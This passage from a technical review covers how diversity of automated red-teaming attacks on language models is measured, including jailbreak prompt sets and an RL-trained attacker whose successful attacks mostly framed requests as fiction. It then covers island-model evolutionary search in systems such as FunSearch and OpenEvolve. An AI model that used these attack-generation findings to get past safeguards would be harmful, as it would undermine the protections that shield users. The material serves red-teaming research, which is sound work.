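Self-BLEU remains popular partly because earlier studies used it. *PersonaTeaming* (2026) uses 1 − self-BLEU as its main measure for that reason, and compares single words. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) compares sequences of two to five words and adds embedding distance to capture meaning. The two papers' self-BLEU scores are therefore not comparable.

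Ding, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *RedTopic*, checked such measures on sets of jailbreak prompts where they knew what varied. Some sets put many harmful topics into one template (the fixed wording around a request), while others put one topic into many templates. Besides measures of wording and sentence embeddings, they tested a measure of topic that compares prompts and replies using the internal representations of a small Llama Guard model. The first two rows below are each averages over three sets.

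| Set of prompts | Wording | Sentence embedding | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| One template, many topics | 0.02 | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| Many templates, one topic | 0.06 | 0.41 | 0.04 |
| Many templates, many topics | 0.18 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

The sets with many templates score higher than those with many topics when diversity is measured with sentence embeddings, and lower when it is measured by topic. Either measure might be useful to a tester. But if the target's weakness lies in one template, using that template on a hundred topics reveals the same flaw a hundred times, and the topic measure would still score the result as highly diverse.

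The topic measure also depends on the model used to compute it. When Ding and colleagues replaced Llama Guard with another safety classifier, DuoGuard, sets with a single topic scored slightly higher on average than sets with many topics (0.134 versus 0.127).

Embedding distance also varies with length. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, and measured how varied its attacks on each request were. Before training, the average distance was about 0.25 among the shortest third of pairs and 0.20 among the longest third. Training made the attacks longer, so some of the apparent loss of diversity came from length. Over three runs, the loss was 36% to 40% without accounting for length, and 28% to 33% when Tava compared only pairs of similar length.

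Tava counted two attacks as near-duplicates if their embeddings had a similarity above 0.95. The share of such pairs rose from 0–4.5% before training to 13–21% after it. Most pairs were still below the cutoff, but Tava points out that two paraphrases using the same template can also fall below it. Tava did not measure the number of distinct templates.

Some researchers try to count strategies directly. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) used GPT-4o to sort about 250 attacks from each of two attackers into 35 known tactics. It then computes the entropy H = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i, where p_i is the share of attacks that use tactic i, and an effective number of strategies, 2^H. Four equally common tactics give a value of 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of the attacks and the others for 10% each, the value drops to about 2.6.

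Tava's runs show why such a count is useful. At the end of the first run, 79% of successful attacks belonged to one family, which presents the request as fiction or a hypothetical. At the end of the third run, the largest family had 32%, and three others had between 17% and 30% each. Yet the two runs had lost almost the same share of their embedding diversity, 36% and 38%. The family labels are rough because a program assigned each attack to the nearest of seven short descriptions, and an attack that combined two techniques still got one label. A list of tactics, like a grid, can also have gaps.

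### Whether two prompts exploit the same weakness

None of these measures establishes whether two prompts work for the same reason. Similar prompts can expose different weaknesses. For example, most text measures would put "Which country has the largest population?" close to "Which of China and India does not have the largest population?" A model that gets both wrong may fail the first because its knowledge predates India overtaking China, and the second because it overlooks the word "not".

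Conversely, the questions about Australia's former seat of parliament and the Olympics before London contain the same trap, but grouping by text similarity would probably put them in different species, and a grid of topics would put them in different cells. Wang and colleagues point out more generally that prompts far apart in wording or in embedding space are not necessarily different attacks.

The response profile in ToxSearch-S reflects the target's behaviour a little more closely, but it records the kind of reply, not its cause. A more direct way to test whether species exploit the same weakness would be to train the target to resist the prompts in one species and see which other species also stop working. Species that fail together probably share a weakness, provided that the training has not simply made the model refuse more of everything. Neither of the two larger speciation studies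 included such a test.

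## How island populations exchange candidates

The program divides the population into separate groups, called islands, at the start, lets each group evolve by itself, and occasionally copies a few candidates from one group to another. Unlike species and grid cells, islands don't require a way to tell whether two prompts are alike. Two islands can end up with very different questions just by chance.

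In the trivia example, one early success filled the whole population with treaty questions. With eight islands, variants of that question can at first fill only one of them. The other seven still hold questions about chemistry or sport until a copy of the treaty question arrives.

### The algorithm and its settings

With m islands and a migration every τ generations, the algorithm runs as follows:

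```
create m islands, each with its own population P[i]
for t = 1, 2, 3, ... until the evaluation budget runs out:
    for each island i:
        rewrite and score candidates from P[i]
        keep the better ones in P[i]
    if t is a multiple of τ:
        for each island i:
            outbox[i] ← copies of k candidates from P[i]
        for each link i → j in the topology:
            let the candidates in outbox[i] compete for places in P[j]
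```

The program fills every outbox before it delivers anything. Otherwise, a candidate could pass through several islands in a single migration. Migration copies candidates and leaves the originals in place.

| Setting | What it decides | Example for trivia questions |
|---|---|---|
| Number of islands, m | How many populations evolve separately | 8 |
| Topology | Which islands send candidates to which | A ring, where each island sends to both neighbours |
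| Migration interval, τ | How many generations pass between migrations | 10 |
| Number of migrants, k | How many candidates each island copies | 1 |
| Emigration rule | Which candidates the island copies | Its hardest question |
| Immigration rule | Which candidate a newcomer replaces | The easiest question, if the newcomer is harder |

The size of a generation also affects how many migrations occur. A budget of 2,000 evaluations gives each of eight islands 250. If an island tries one rewrite per generation, the run lasts 250 generations and includes 25 migrations. If it tries 25 rewrites per generation, the run lasts ten generations, and the only migration comes at the end, when it can no longer affect the search.

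### How fast a leading candidate spreads

Suppose that, just after a migration, one of eight islands finds a question that beats every other question in the search. On a complete topology, where every island sends to every other, the question reaches the other seven islands at the next migration, ten generations later. On a two-way ring, where each island sends only to its two neighbours, the number of islands that hold the question grows from one to three, five, seven and finally eight, which takes four migrations, or 40 generations.

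*The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) uses the diameter of a topology as a guide to how long a new best candidate takes to reach every island. The diameter D is the largest number of links on the shortest path between any two islands. If migration happens every τ generations, the candidate needs at most D × τ generations to reach every island, or up to τ fewer if it appears just before a migration.

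| Topology for eight islands | Diameter | Generations to reach all islands (τ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 1 | 10 |
| Cube, with an island at each corner and links along the edges | 3 | 30 |
| Two-way ring | 4 | 40 |
| One-way ring | 7 | 70 |

Adding islands widens the gap. With 16 islands, a complete topology still needs ten generations, while a two-way ring needs 80.

These times hold only if each island on the route copies the candidate and the next island accepts it. If islands pick their migrants partly at random and copy the leader only half the time, each link takes two migrations on average, and a four-link route takes 80 generations instead of 40.

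### Constant migration and no migration

If every island sends its best candidate to every other island in every generation, the search behaves much like one large population. A new best candidate reaches every island one generation later, and its rewrites can start to displace the other candidates on all eight islands at once.

Without migration, eight islands are independent restarts, each with an eighth of the budget. This works well when success depends on one early choice that can go either way. Sudholt gives the example of searching for a route that uses every edge exactly once in a graph made of two loops that share a single point. A route that grows inside one loop eventually reaches the shared point. With probability 1/3, it then closes the first loop instead of entering the second. This mistake raises the number of steps needed from the order of E³ to E⁴, where E is the number of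 edges. The probability that all eight islands make it is 1 in 6,561.

Frequent migration can destroy this advantage. The first island to pass the shared point has the longest route, so copies of that route may replace those on the other islands before they pass the point independently. All eight islands then follow the same route past that point. With migration this frequent, the speedup grows at most logarithmically with the number of islands.

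Independent restarts rarely succeed, however, when a search involves many such choices in a row. If each choice goes right half the time, a run gets ten right once in 1,024 attempts, so eight runs have less than a 1% chance of success. Migration can help by replacing candidates on islands where a choice went wrong with candidates from islands where it went right.

Sudholt's survey presents an artificial problem for which Lässig and Sudholt proved that migration makes the search much faster. The search has to fill a string of n bits with ones, one block at a time. In each block, a run of zeros at first raises the fitness as much as a run of ones, but beyond a certain length, adding zeros no longer raises it. A search that has followed the zeros to that point can escape only by flipping the whole run at once. A single population, or a set of independent ones, needs exponential time with high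 probability, while islands with suitable migration need only on the order of n² generations.

This proof depends on the timing of migration. If migration comes too early, an island that has settled on zeros is still as fit as one that has settled on ones, and may overwrite it. Migration also copies the bits of later blocks, so many islands become identical there and could all settle on the same value in the next block. The islands need time without migration for mutation to make those bits differ again.

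### Why a ring can beat a complete topology

The proof by Lässig and Sudholt requires a topology that spreads good solutions quickly. Frahnow and Kötzing (2018), in *Ring Migration Topology Helps Bypassing Local Optima*, constructed a problem called FORK where slow spread is better. A candidate is again a string of n bits, and its fitness is the number of ones, with two exceptions. If the string has zeros in exactly the first r places, it scores n + 1. If it has zeros in exactly the last r places, it scores n + 2, the highest possible score. With n = 10 and r = 2, the important strings are:

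| String | Fitness | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 1111111111 | 10 | End of the easy climb |
| 0011111111 | 11 | Trap |
| 1111111100 | 12 | Optimum |

Mutation flips each bit with probability 1/n, and the search keeps the result if it is at least as fit. The search easily reaches all ones. From there, reaching the optimum requires flipping two particular bits and no others, which happens about once in 232 attempts. The search is equally likely to reach the trap. Moving from the trap to the optimum requires flipping four particular bits at once, which happens about once in 18,800 attempts.

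In general, the step from all ones takes on the order of n^r attempts, and escaping the trap takes on the order of n^(2r). A search with a single candidate falls into the trap half the time, so it takes on the order of n^(2r) attempts on average. For islands, Frahnow and Kötzing count the total evaluations across all islands until every island holds the optimum.

| Arrangement | Evaluations, ignoring constant factors |
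|---|---|
| Single candidate | n^(2r) |
| m islands without migration | at least m · n^(2r) · log m |
| Complete topology, best settings | n^(1.5r) |
| Ring, suitable settings | at most n^r · (log n)² |

With n = 100 and r = 2, a single candidate needs on the order of 100 million evaluations, a complete topology 1 million, and a ring 200,000 (10,000 times a logarithmic factor of about 20). Any search that learns only from fitness scores needs at least on the order of n^r evaluations on this type of problem, which is 10,000 here.

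The exponent 1.5r for the complete topology comes from balancing two costs. When one island falls into the trap, the next migration pulls in every island that has not found the optimum. Together the islands need about n^r evaluations to find the optimum, and they make m·τ evaluations between migrations. If migration is rare, the chance that the trap spreads first is roughly n^r/(m·τ). Escaping then costs n^(2r) evaluations, so the average loss is n^(3r)/(m·τ). But rare migration also delays the optimum once some island has found it, which costs about m·τ. The sum

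n^(3r)/(m·τ) + m·τ

is smallest when m·τ = n^(1.5r), and its order is then also n^(1.5r).

On a ring, the trap spreads to at most two more islands per migration. The other islands stay at all ones and keep searching, and one of them will probably find the optimum before the trap reaches them all. The optimum scores one point more than the trap, so it then replaces the trap island by island.

Even with slower migration, a complete topology is more likely than a ring to spread a candidate early. In Frahnow and Kötzing's model, migration occurs with probability 1/τ in each generation, so the average interval is τ generations. With eight islands, a complete topology with τ = 40 and a two-way ring with τ = 10 both take 40 generations on average to spread a candidate everywhere. The chance of this happening within ten generations is 22% on the complete topology, which needs only one migration,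 and 1.3% on the ring, which needs four. The ring is therefore much less likely to spread a candidate stuck at a local optimum before the other islands have had time to search.

The ring's advantage depends on requiring every island to reach the optimum. If only one island has to reach it, islands without migration also need only on the order of n^r evaluations in total, provided there are enough of them (about r log n). Frahnow and Kötzing chose the stricter requirement because a realistic search may meet many forks in a row, and would run out of good islands if it lost half of them at each one. They left the proof for a series of forks to future work. This theory gives a tester little reason to prefer a ring to restarts if they need only one copy of a hard question and expect only one fork.

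### Why the proofs do not transfer directly to prompts

The exponents in these results arise because mutation flips each bit independently, so escaping a trap requires several unlikely changes at once. A language model can turn a treaty question into a chemistry question in a single rewrite if the program prompts it to. Nobody knows what n and r would be for such a search, or whether its traps are nearly as hard to escape. The results also describe how the number of evaluations grows as n becomes large, while a prompt search may be limited to 2,000.

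The proofs also rely on the islands evolving more or less independently. On FORK, each island is equally likely to reach the trap or the optimum first. Eight islands that use the same language model share its biases, and in the experiments on repeated mutation, some models kept returning to the same few forms. If the mutator tends to produce treaty questions, all eight islands may arrive at them without any migration. Giving the islands different starting questions, mutation instructions or models might restore some independence.

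Migration can also spread scoring errors. On FORK, the optimum always outscores the trap, but in a prompt search the trap may be a failed candidate wrongly given the maximum score. No other candidate could beat it, and migration would copy it to every island. Rescoring each migrant before it leaves would help prevent this and would add little computation, since a program sends far fewer candidates than it evaluates.

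The general lesson about timing probably carries over to prompt search. Islands need enough time apart to develop alternatives, and enough contact to replace the ones that fail. Experiments would need to determine how long islands should stay apart in a prompt search.

### How FunSearch resets weak islands

*Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models* (Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues, 2023) uses FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system, to evolve short programs for open mathematical problems. FunSearch has islands but does not arrange them in a ring or use ordinary migration. All islands start with the same program. To create a new program, the system picks an island at random, shows the language model two programs from it, and stores the result on the same island.

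Every four hours, FunSearch ranks the islands by their best program and deletes every program on the worse half. It then restarts each emptied island with a single program, the best one from a randomly chosen surviving island. Romera-Paredes and colleagues compare islands to small parallel experiments. Resets end the experiments that are stuck and give the promising ones more time.

With eight islands, four survive each reset and four restart. The best program in the search seeds one restarted island on average, but there is a 32% chance, (3/4)⁴, that it seeds none. It therefore spreads more slowly and less predictably than it would on a complete topology with ordinary migration.

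A reset deletes a whole population, including any weak but unusual programs that could have led to better ones, whereas a migrant usually displaces only one candidate. With resets, surviving islands receive no programs from outside, so a strong newcomer cannot take them over. But the search can never combine programs from two surviving islands, because each prompt contains programs from only one island and each new island starts from a single program.

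FunSearch also preserves variety within each island. It groups programs by signature, the list of a program's scores on the test inputs, so two programs with the same average score can belong to different groups. The system first picks a group and then a program within it, favouring shorter programs. It picks groups with a formula like the one Ferret uses to pick cells, but favours high scores instead of low ones. The formula's temperature falls as the island collects programs, which concentrates the search on the highest-scoring groups, and periodically resets to its starting value. A search for trivia questions could build a similar signature by recording which of several models answer each question wrongly. This would group questions by their effect instead of their wording.

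The cap set problem asks for the largest set of points with no three on a line. In eight dimensions, FunSearch found a set of 512 points, larger than any previously known. Only 4 of 140 experiments found a set of that size, so using islands and resets within an experiment did not remove the need to run many separate experiments.

### Putting a grid inside every island

AlphaEvolve, the successor to FunSearch, can evolve whole files of code. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe its population only briefly in *AlphaEvolve*, writing that an algorithm "inspired by a combination of the MAP elites algorithm" and island models manages the stored programs. The system's results, such as a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, therefore do not show how much islands or grids contribute.

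OpenEvolve is an open-source system of the same kind with public rules, which *ThetaEvolve* (2025) describes in detail. A new program normally joins its parent's island. Each island has its own MAP-Elites grid, so the new program competes only with the program in its cell on that island. The system also keeps a separate list of the best programs across all islands, which it draws on to refine strong candidates.

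OpenEvolve arranges its islands in a ring. An example in its documentation uses five islands, a population of 500 and a migration interval of 20. Users can substitute their own rules for migration or for filling a cell. The system can also evolve prompts, and its documentation reports that the system as a whole, not the islands alone, improved accuracy by 23% on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

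Several later systems keep this structure but restrict which candidates can migrate. In *RankEvolve* (2026), the top fraction of each island moves to adjacent islands at fixed intervals, but a program can migrate only once. Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) use a similar rule in *CODEEVOLVE* and also never copy an island's best program to another island. Their default is a two-way ring with a migration rate of 0.1, and they recommend five or ten islands.

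These restrictions change the earlier calculation of spread time. A program that may migrate only once can reach the neighbouring islands but cannot travel further around the ring. Its idea spreads further only if a rewritten version performs well enough to migrate too. In the system of Assumpção and colleagues, an island's leading program does not spread until a better one replaces it.

*AgenticEvolve* (2026) lets the language model decide whether to use candidates from other islands. Each island has an agent that writes and tests programs. At intervals, the system collects the grid elites of the two neighbouring islands and lists the fittest ones for the agent. An agent could in principle take one useful idea from a migrant without letting it displace an existing candidate. It could also ignore good migrants, or copy the highest-scoring one every time.

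A language model can spread ideas between islands even when no candidate migrates, because its prompt can include programs other than the parent it is rewriting. *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness* (2026) notes that OpenEvolve also shows the model several "inspiration" programs from a MAP-Elites grid. The system in *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) takes parents only from its five islands and all five inspirations from an archive. One of these inspirations is always the current best program, so its ideas can influence every island in the next round, however slowly the islands exchange parents. In such a system, the migration interval and topology are poor measures of how isolated the islands are.

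### What the grid and the islands each contribute

Suppose each of eight islands in the trivia search has its own grid of three topics and three lengths. On one island, the cell for medium-length geography holds a treaty question with a fitness of 0.9. On another, the same cell holds a question about former capitals with a fitness of 0.85. A single archive would keep only the treaty question, but with islands the search can develop both, so the question about capitals can still lead to a harder one.

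The grid limits which questions a migrant can replace. When the treaty question migrates to the second island, it replaces the question about capitals and leaves the other eight cells unchanged. In an island population without a grid, it would compete with every question there, and its rewrites could soon displace the questions about chemistry and sport.

The grid thus limits the damage from migration, but the islands can still become alike. If the best question for each cell eventually reaches every island, all eight grids hold the same nine questions, and the search gains little from keeping them apart. Rules against repeated migration slow this convergence.

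How much protection the grid gives depends on its features. The systems for evolving programs mostly use general features, such as code length and difference from other programs. Two programs that use quite different methods can therefore share a cell, so preserving different methods depends more on the islands. OpenEvolve and the system of Assumpção and colleagues can also use performance as a feature. A mediocre program then competes mainly with other mediocre programs and may survive as a stepping stone to a better one.

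Giving each island its own grid spreads the evaluations over many more cells. Eight grids of nine cells have 72 cells, so 2,000 evaluations allow about 28 attempts per cell, compared with 222 for a single grid. With 100 cells per grid, going from one grid to eight lowers the average from 20 attempts per cell to 2.5, too few for most cells to improve much before the run ends. A run with few evaluations therefore works better with a few islands or a coarse grid.

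To compare such a search with a single archive, a tester first has to merge the islands' grids, keeping the best question for each cell. The merged grid can cover more cells than any one island's grid, but its highest possible QD-score is still 9. Adding up the eight islands' scores instead would count eight copies of the same question as eight successes.

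## What experiments show about islands in language-model search

Most controlled tests of islands in language-model search use programs, formulas or material designs rather than prompts, so they give little direct guidance on how many islands a prompt search needs. Two problems should still carry over. Splitting a fixed budget leaves less for each island, and the language model that generates mutations is of the same kind, with the same tendency to repeat favoured forms.

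Searches over programs or formulas differ from prompt searches mainly in scoring. A computer can measure a program's speed or a formula's error directly, but most prompt searches rely on a fallible judge, and migration can spread prompts the judge overrated to every island.

### Dividing the evaluation budget

With a budget of 1,000 evaluations, a single island can run for 1,000 steps, but ten islands can run for only 100 steps each. Adding islands therefore allows more independent starts but leaves fewer steps to develop each one.

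Suppose a trivia search with a total of 1,000 evaluations can reach very hard questions only if it finds the right kind of trap early. Each island has a 20% chance of finding one, and then needs 150 evaluations to refine it. Without migration, a single island succeeds 20% of the time. With five islands of 200 evaluations each, at least one succeeds 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵). Ten islands never succeed, because each has only 100 evaluations. If refinement took only 80 evaluations, ten islands would do best, at 89%. If it took 600, only the single island could finish.

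*LLEMA* (Abhyankar, Kabra and colleagues, 2025) tested this tradeoff in a search for new materials. A language model proposes a compound and its crystal structure, and databases or trained models supply its properties. The experiment split 250 iterations among one, five or ten islands that did not exchange candidates. The table shows the hit rate, the percentage of proposed materials that met every requirement of the task.

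| Islands | Iterations per island | Semiconductors | High-k dielectrics | Acoustic substrates | Hard ceramics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 250 | 18.6 | 5.6 | 22.0 | 5.7 |
| 5 | about 50 | 33.6 | 20.0 | 59.9 | 31.0 |
| 10 | about 25 | 24.5 | 20.3 | 26.8 | 16.2 |

The table shows the best results for five islands, but these may come from longer runs, since all four figures are identical to those in the paper's main results. For semiconductors, Abhyankar and colleagues also describe a hit rate of about 27% after 250 iterations and 33% near 1,000, and the table's 33.6% fits the longer run. At 27%, five islands would have only a small lead over ten. The comparison between one island and ten doesn't have this problem, and ten islands did better on all four tasks with only 25 iterations each.

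The best number of islands can differ between tasks even within one system. *AdaEvolve* (Cemri, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) evolved some programs to pack 26 circles into a square with the largest possible sum of radii, and others to filter a noisy signal. Each search had 100 iterations. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of three runs, and higher scores are better.

| Version | Circle packing | Signal processing |
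|---|---|---|
| Two islands throughout | 2.6187 ± 0.007 | 0.5512 ± 0.024 |
| Five islands throughout | 2.5891 ± 0.018 | 0.6085 ± 0.081 |
| Full system, which can add islands | 2.6294 ± 0.003 | 0.7178 ± 0.019 |
| Full system, visiting islands in turn | 2.6180 ± 0.005 | 0.6190 ± 0.054 |
| Full system without generated strategies | 2.5213 ± 0.028 | 0.5476 ± 0.011 |

Two islands did better than five on circle packing but worse on signal processing. With three runs each, neither result is reliable, and the signal-processing gap is smaller than the spread among the five-island runs.

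The full system starts a new island when all existing ones stop improving, and Cemri and colleagues credit this feature for its lead over the fixed versions. But in the one signal-processing run they describe in detail, the system reached 0.718 without ever adding an island, so something else must explain that result. The 0.7178 in the table also matches the best of three runs in the paper's main results, where the mean is 0.698.

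The last row shows the largest loss on both problems. When progress stalls, the full system has a language model analyze the failed attempts and propose a different general approach, such as replacing a greedy method with dynamic programming. On circle packing, removing this step reduced performance far more than changing the number of islands did.

A search can also give more of its budget to islands that are still improving. The full system in *AdaEvolve* treats this as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each iteration it picks the island k with the highest value of

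R_k / V_k + √2 · √(ln N / n_k)

R_k is the sum of island k's improvements and V_k is the number of visits to it, both discounted so that recent ones count most. The first term therefore favours islands that have improved recently. N is the number of iterations so far and n_k is the number run on island k, so the second term favours islands that have had few iterations.

The system divides each improvement by the best score on any island. If it divided by the island's own previous score instead, an island that rose from 1 to 1.5 would look more productive than one that rose from 100 to 110.

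Visiting the islands in turn gave lower scores than this rule, especially on signal processing. But the formula, as written, barely favors productive islands. With two islands, one stalled and one whose recent visits each gained 1% of the best score on average, the productive island would get about 51 of the first 100 iterations and the stalled one 49. Large early gains would make the split less even, but the allocation alone seems unlikely to explain the gap in the table.

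### One population or several

In *PACEvolve*, Yan, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared one island with two over more runs. The task was to find an equation for an oscillator's motion from data. They ran each version ten times for 1,000 iterations and reported the base-10 logarithm of the error, so −6 means an error of one millionth.

| Result over ten runs | One island | Two islands |
|---|---|---|
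| Best | −8.23 | −8.24 |
| 75th percentile | −6.33 | −7.64 |
| Mean | −5.87 | −6.11 |
| Worst | −4.71 | −4.73 |

Adding a second island hardly changed the best and worst runs. It improved the fairly good runs, where the error at the 75th percentile fell about twentyfold. This makes sense if a second island helps mainly when one of the two has found something worth copying to the other.

Two islands also produced faster code for 13 of 16 operations on a graphics processor, though the code for one of the other three was 2.3 times slower. Yan and colleagues do not say in the main text whether the two islands shared the 1,000 iterations or had 1,000 each. If each had 1,000, some of the gain could come from the larger budget.

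Li and Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Adaptive Graph-of-Islands Evolution for Automatic Feature Engineering with LLMs*, found a clearer advantage for islands. Their system writes short programs that compute new columns from the existing ones in a data table, to help a separate model make predictions. A program might divide a week's average sales by the sales three days ago. Each of the system's five islands is assigned one family of operations, such as arithmetic, group averages or changes over time.

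Li and Ramakrishnan removed or changed parts of the system and compared performance on 29 datasets, with five runs each. Replacing the islands with a single population caused the largest loss. Islands without assigned families also did worse than specialized islands that exchanged nothing. Assigning different families to the islands therefore seems to matter more than separation or exchange alone. The losses appear only in a chart, which shows their order more clearly than their size.

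A search over prompts would similarly assign one island to questions phrased in the negative and another to questions whose answers have changed recently. As with a fixed grid, the tester would have to think of these types of question in advance.

Having islands evidently does not decide which system does better when whole systems are compared, and such systems differ in much more than their islands. Cemri and colleagues ran OpenEvolve, which has islands with grids, and GEPA, which keeps a single pool, for the same number of iterations on six mathematical problems. With GPT-5 as the mutator, GEPA's average beat or tied OpenEvolve's on all six. With Gemini 3 Pro, GEPA's average was higher on only two. On a set of 172 programming problems, again with GPT-5, OpenEvolve averaged 50.8 points and GEPA 43.0.

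### Migrating when an island stalls

In tests by Li and Ramakrishnan, migration at fixed intervals did worse than migration triggered by stagnation. A fixed interval can interrupt an island that is still improving and delay migration for one that has stalled. Their system treats an island as stalled when its best score has risen by an average of no more than 0.01 per generation over five generations.

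The system then has to choose which island to borrow from. It keeps a weight w for each ordered pair of islands and updates it after a transfer:

w ← 0.7 · w + 0.3 · (improvement from the transfer)

When an island stalls, it receives migrants from the island with the highest weight. Choosing the source island at random performed even worse than migrating at fixed intervals. Random migration could also hurt prompt searches, because a migrant may have little in common with the questions already on the island.

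In Yan and colleagues' system, a stalled island can either borrow from another island or return to an earlier state of its own search. The system detects a stall by measuring how much of the remaining gap to the best possible result each iteration closes. If the best possible error is 0, an island that goes from 0.10 to 0.08 has closed 20% of the gap, and so has one that goes from 0.010 to 0.008, although its absolute gain is ten times smaller. The system keeps a running average of this share and intervenes when the average falls below a threshold.

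A lagging island tends to borrow from a more successful one, while the leading island tends to backtrack because it has little to gain from the others. Two islands that have made similar progress tend to backtrack if their results are poor and combine ideas if their results are good.

Yan and colleagues added these parts one at a time on the oscillator task. Backtracking eliminated the worst runs but slightly weakened the best ones, because it used iterations that could have refined a good equation. Adding exchange between islands then improved the mean and the 75th percentile. They did not test the same islands with a fixed migration interval, so the experiment does not isolate the benefit of the timing.

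### Mixing ideas while keeping islands distinct

Zhang and Lu (2026), in *Rethinking Code Similarity for Automated Algorithm Design with LLMs*, found that more mixing between islands helped, although isolation is meant to preserve variety. FunSearch normally shows the language model two programs from the same island. They modified it so that the two programs come from different islands with probability p. On a mathematical task with ten islands and 10,000 evaluations, results improved as they raised p from 0 to 0.5, the highest value they tried.

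The two findings are compatible because this kind of mixing does not merge the islands. The system compares the new program's behaviour with that of the programs on every island and stores it on the island it resembles most, which may not be either parent's. The mixing itself copies no programs between islands, although the system still periodically empties its weaker islands and restarts them with programs from the stronger ones, as FunSearch does.

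Behaviour here means the sequence of partial solutions that a program produces while it runs. For a program that plans a route, each partial solution is the list of cities visited so far. Two programs with nearly identical code can behave differently if one always picks the nearest city and the other the farthest.

Programs within an island were more alike than in ordinary FunSearch, and the islands differed more from one another. When Zhang and Lu skipped the initial sorting by behaviour, results were much worse, even with p at 0.5. Mixing parents therefore seems to help when something else keeps the islands distinct.

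The full method shortened routes from 25.2% to 17.4% above the best known length, averaged over three runs. On the task used to test mixing, the improvement was only from 5.8% to 5.2%, which is within the spread between runs. The evidence for sorting by behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence for any particular value of p.

In a trivia search, the mutator might receive a negatively phrased question from one island and a question about a former capital from another. It could combine them into "Which of these cities has never been Australia's seat of government?" The program would then store the question with whichever group it resembles. Measuring that resemblance requires a measure of behaviour that suits prompts, such as which of several models answer the question wrongly.

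In *TIDE* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the form of migration depends on how similar two islands' programs are in structure. If the structures are similar, the best program on one island replaces the worst on the other. This loses little variety, because the islands have already converged. If the structures differ, a language model describes the main idea of the best program in words, and the other island's mutator receives only that description. The mutator can then use the idea in its own island's kind of program.

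### Different models on different islands

Islands that share a mutator also share its biases, so Donaghy and Rastogi (2026) gave each island a different language model in *DEI*. They tested this on Core War, a game in which small programs run in the same simulated computer memory. Each program tries to survive as long as it can and to crash its opponents by overwriting their instructions.

Each node, the paper's term for an island, has its own MAP-Elites grid, which sorts programs by two features. One combines a program's length with how long it survives, and the other is the share of memory it touches. In each round, a node makes a fixed number of calls to its language model. The model writes a new program from scratch in a tenth of the calls and rewrites a program from the grid in the rest.

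At the end of the round, the node sends its best program, the champion, to the other nodes. There the champion becomes an opponent in later battles. It also enters the grid, but only if its cell is empty.

Donaghy and Rastogi compared three arrangements with nearly the same number of calls. A single node made 250 calls per round, while in the other two arrangements each of four nodes made 62. In one set of searches, all four nodes used the same model. In the mixed search, they used GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers then merged the four grids, keeping the best program for each cell. The last column of the table divides the QD-score by coverage to compare the average elite with a single node's.

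| Arrangement | Coverage | QD-score | Mean fitness, single node = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One node | 63.0% | 20.46 | 1 |
| Four nodes, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 | 1.56 |
| Four nodes, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 | 1.75 |

The search that mixed different models had more than twice the QD-score of a single node. Running four copies of the same model raised average fitness but filled slightly fewer cells than the single node did. Replacing the copies with different models then raised coverage by more than 21 points and average fitness by about 13%. The same-model control is fairly good evidence that the gain in coverage, at least, came from the variety of models rather than from running them in parallel.

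The QD-scores are harder to interpret. A program's fitness is its average share of the survivors multiplied by the number of programs in the battle, so larger battles allow higher scores. Nodes in an ensemble collect opponents from one another, and this alone may raise their scores compared with a single node's. It should affect both ensembles about equally. The paper is also inconsistent, because a chart caption gives the same-model ensemble the highest QD-score in the final round, while the table and the abstract give it to the mixed one.

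Donaghy and Rastogi also tested champions against programs written by people, which provide a common standard. Each of the four models produced its best champions in the mixed ensemble. Claude Sonnet 4.6's champion beat or tied 85% of the human-written programs when the model ran in the mixed ensemble, 82.5% when it ran in a same-model ensemble and 77.5% when it ran alone. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 70%, 54% and 65%. Two of the four models did worse in a same-model ensemble than alone, so running copies of one model in parallel did not consistently help on this measure. The standard deviations reach 14 points, and the paper does not give the number of runs.

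When champions came from a different model, 42% to 48% of them landed in a cell that the receiving node had not filled, compared with 9% to 35% when all nodes used the same model.

The experiment lacks two comparisons that would show how much the islands matter. The first is a single node that alternates among the four models. If it covered as much of the grid, a search could get the benefit of several models without islands. The second is four different models that never exchange champions, which would show what the exchange adds. Donaghy and Rastogi work for Gensyn, which makes the networking software used in the experiment, so an independent replication would be useful.

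A tester can easily try the basic idea in a prompt search by assigning a different mutator to each island, but this may not always add variety. In the paraphrasing experiments by Wang and colleagues, rotating among four models did not break the two-step cycle. However, that task required every text to keep its meaning, while a mutator for trivia questions can change the subject.

### Comparison with repeated sampling

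The simplest alternative to islands is repeated sampling, which means asking the model for many candidates independently and keeping the best. It needs no populations or migration, and every call can run at the same time. An evolutionary search should at least beat repeated sampling with the same budget.

The closest comparison in these experiments comes from Abhyankar and colleagues, who ran four methods for 250 iterations on four materials tasks.

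| Method | Hit rate | Memorization rate |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calls to the model | 4.4% | 95.3% |
| Calls with a memory of earlier results | 15.1% | 58.3% |
| Islands with mutation and crossover | 29.8% | 25.3% |
| Full system, with added rules from chemistry | 30.2% | 16.6% |

The memorization rate measures how often the model proposed compounds already in a standard database. Direct calls mostly returned such compounds, so more samples would have added little. Adding a memory of earlier results, without islands, more than tripled the hit rate. Adding islands, mutation and crossover together then nearly doubled it, so the islands' share of that gain is unknown.

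Other comparisons use unequal budgets. On the 172 programming problems, Cemri and colleagues report an average score of 61.3 for their system, which made 50 calls per problem, and 20.6 for GPT-5 alone, which made one. More than half of the single answers scored zero, so the difference in budget is especially important. If a model finds a useful answer to a problem 5% of the time, at least one of 50 independent answers will be useful 92% of the time.

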